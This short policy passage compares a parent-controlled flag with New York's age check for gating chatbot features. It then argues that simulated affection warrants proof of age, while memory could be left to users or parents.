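The flag requires no identity documents and lets adults stay anonymous. But if a parent never switches it on, a 15-year-old gets the adult version. In New York, a 15-year-old gets the restricted version unless he gets past the age check, but adults who refuse the check also get the restricted version.

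Whether it is worse to restrict a feature or to allow it depends on the feature. Stopping a chatbot from telling an adult it missed him takes away something he may enjoy, but allowing it could do much more harm to a lonely teenager who hears it every night. For many users, restricting memory is the worse mistake, because an assistant that forgets a health condition can be less useful at any age. A legislature could therefore require proof of age for simulated affection and let users, or parents acting for younger children, decide what a chatbot remembers.
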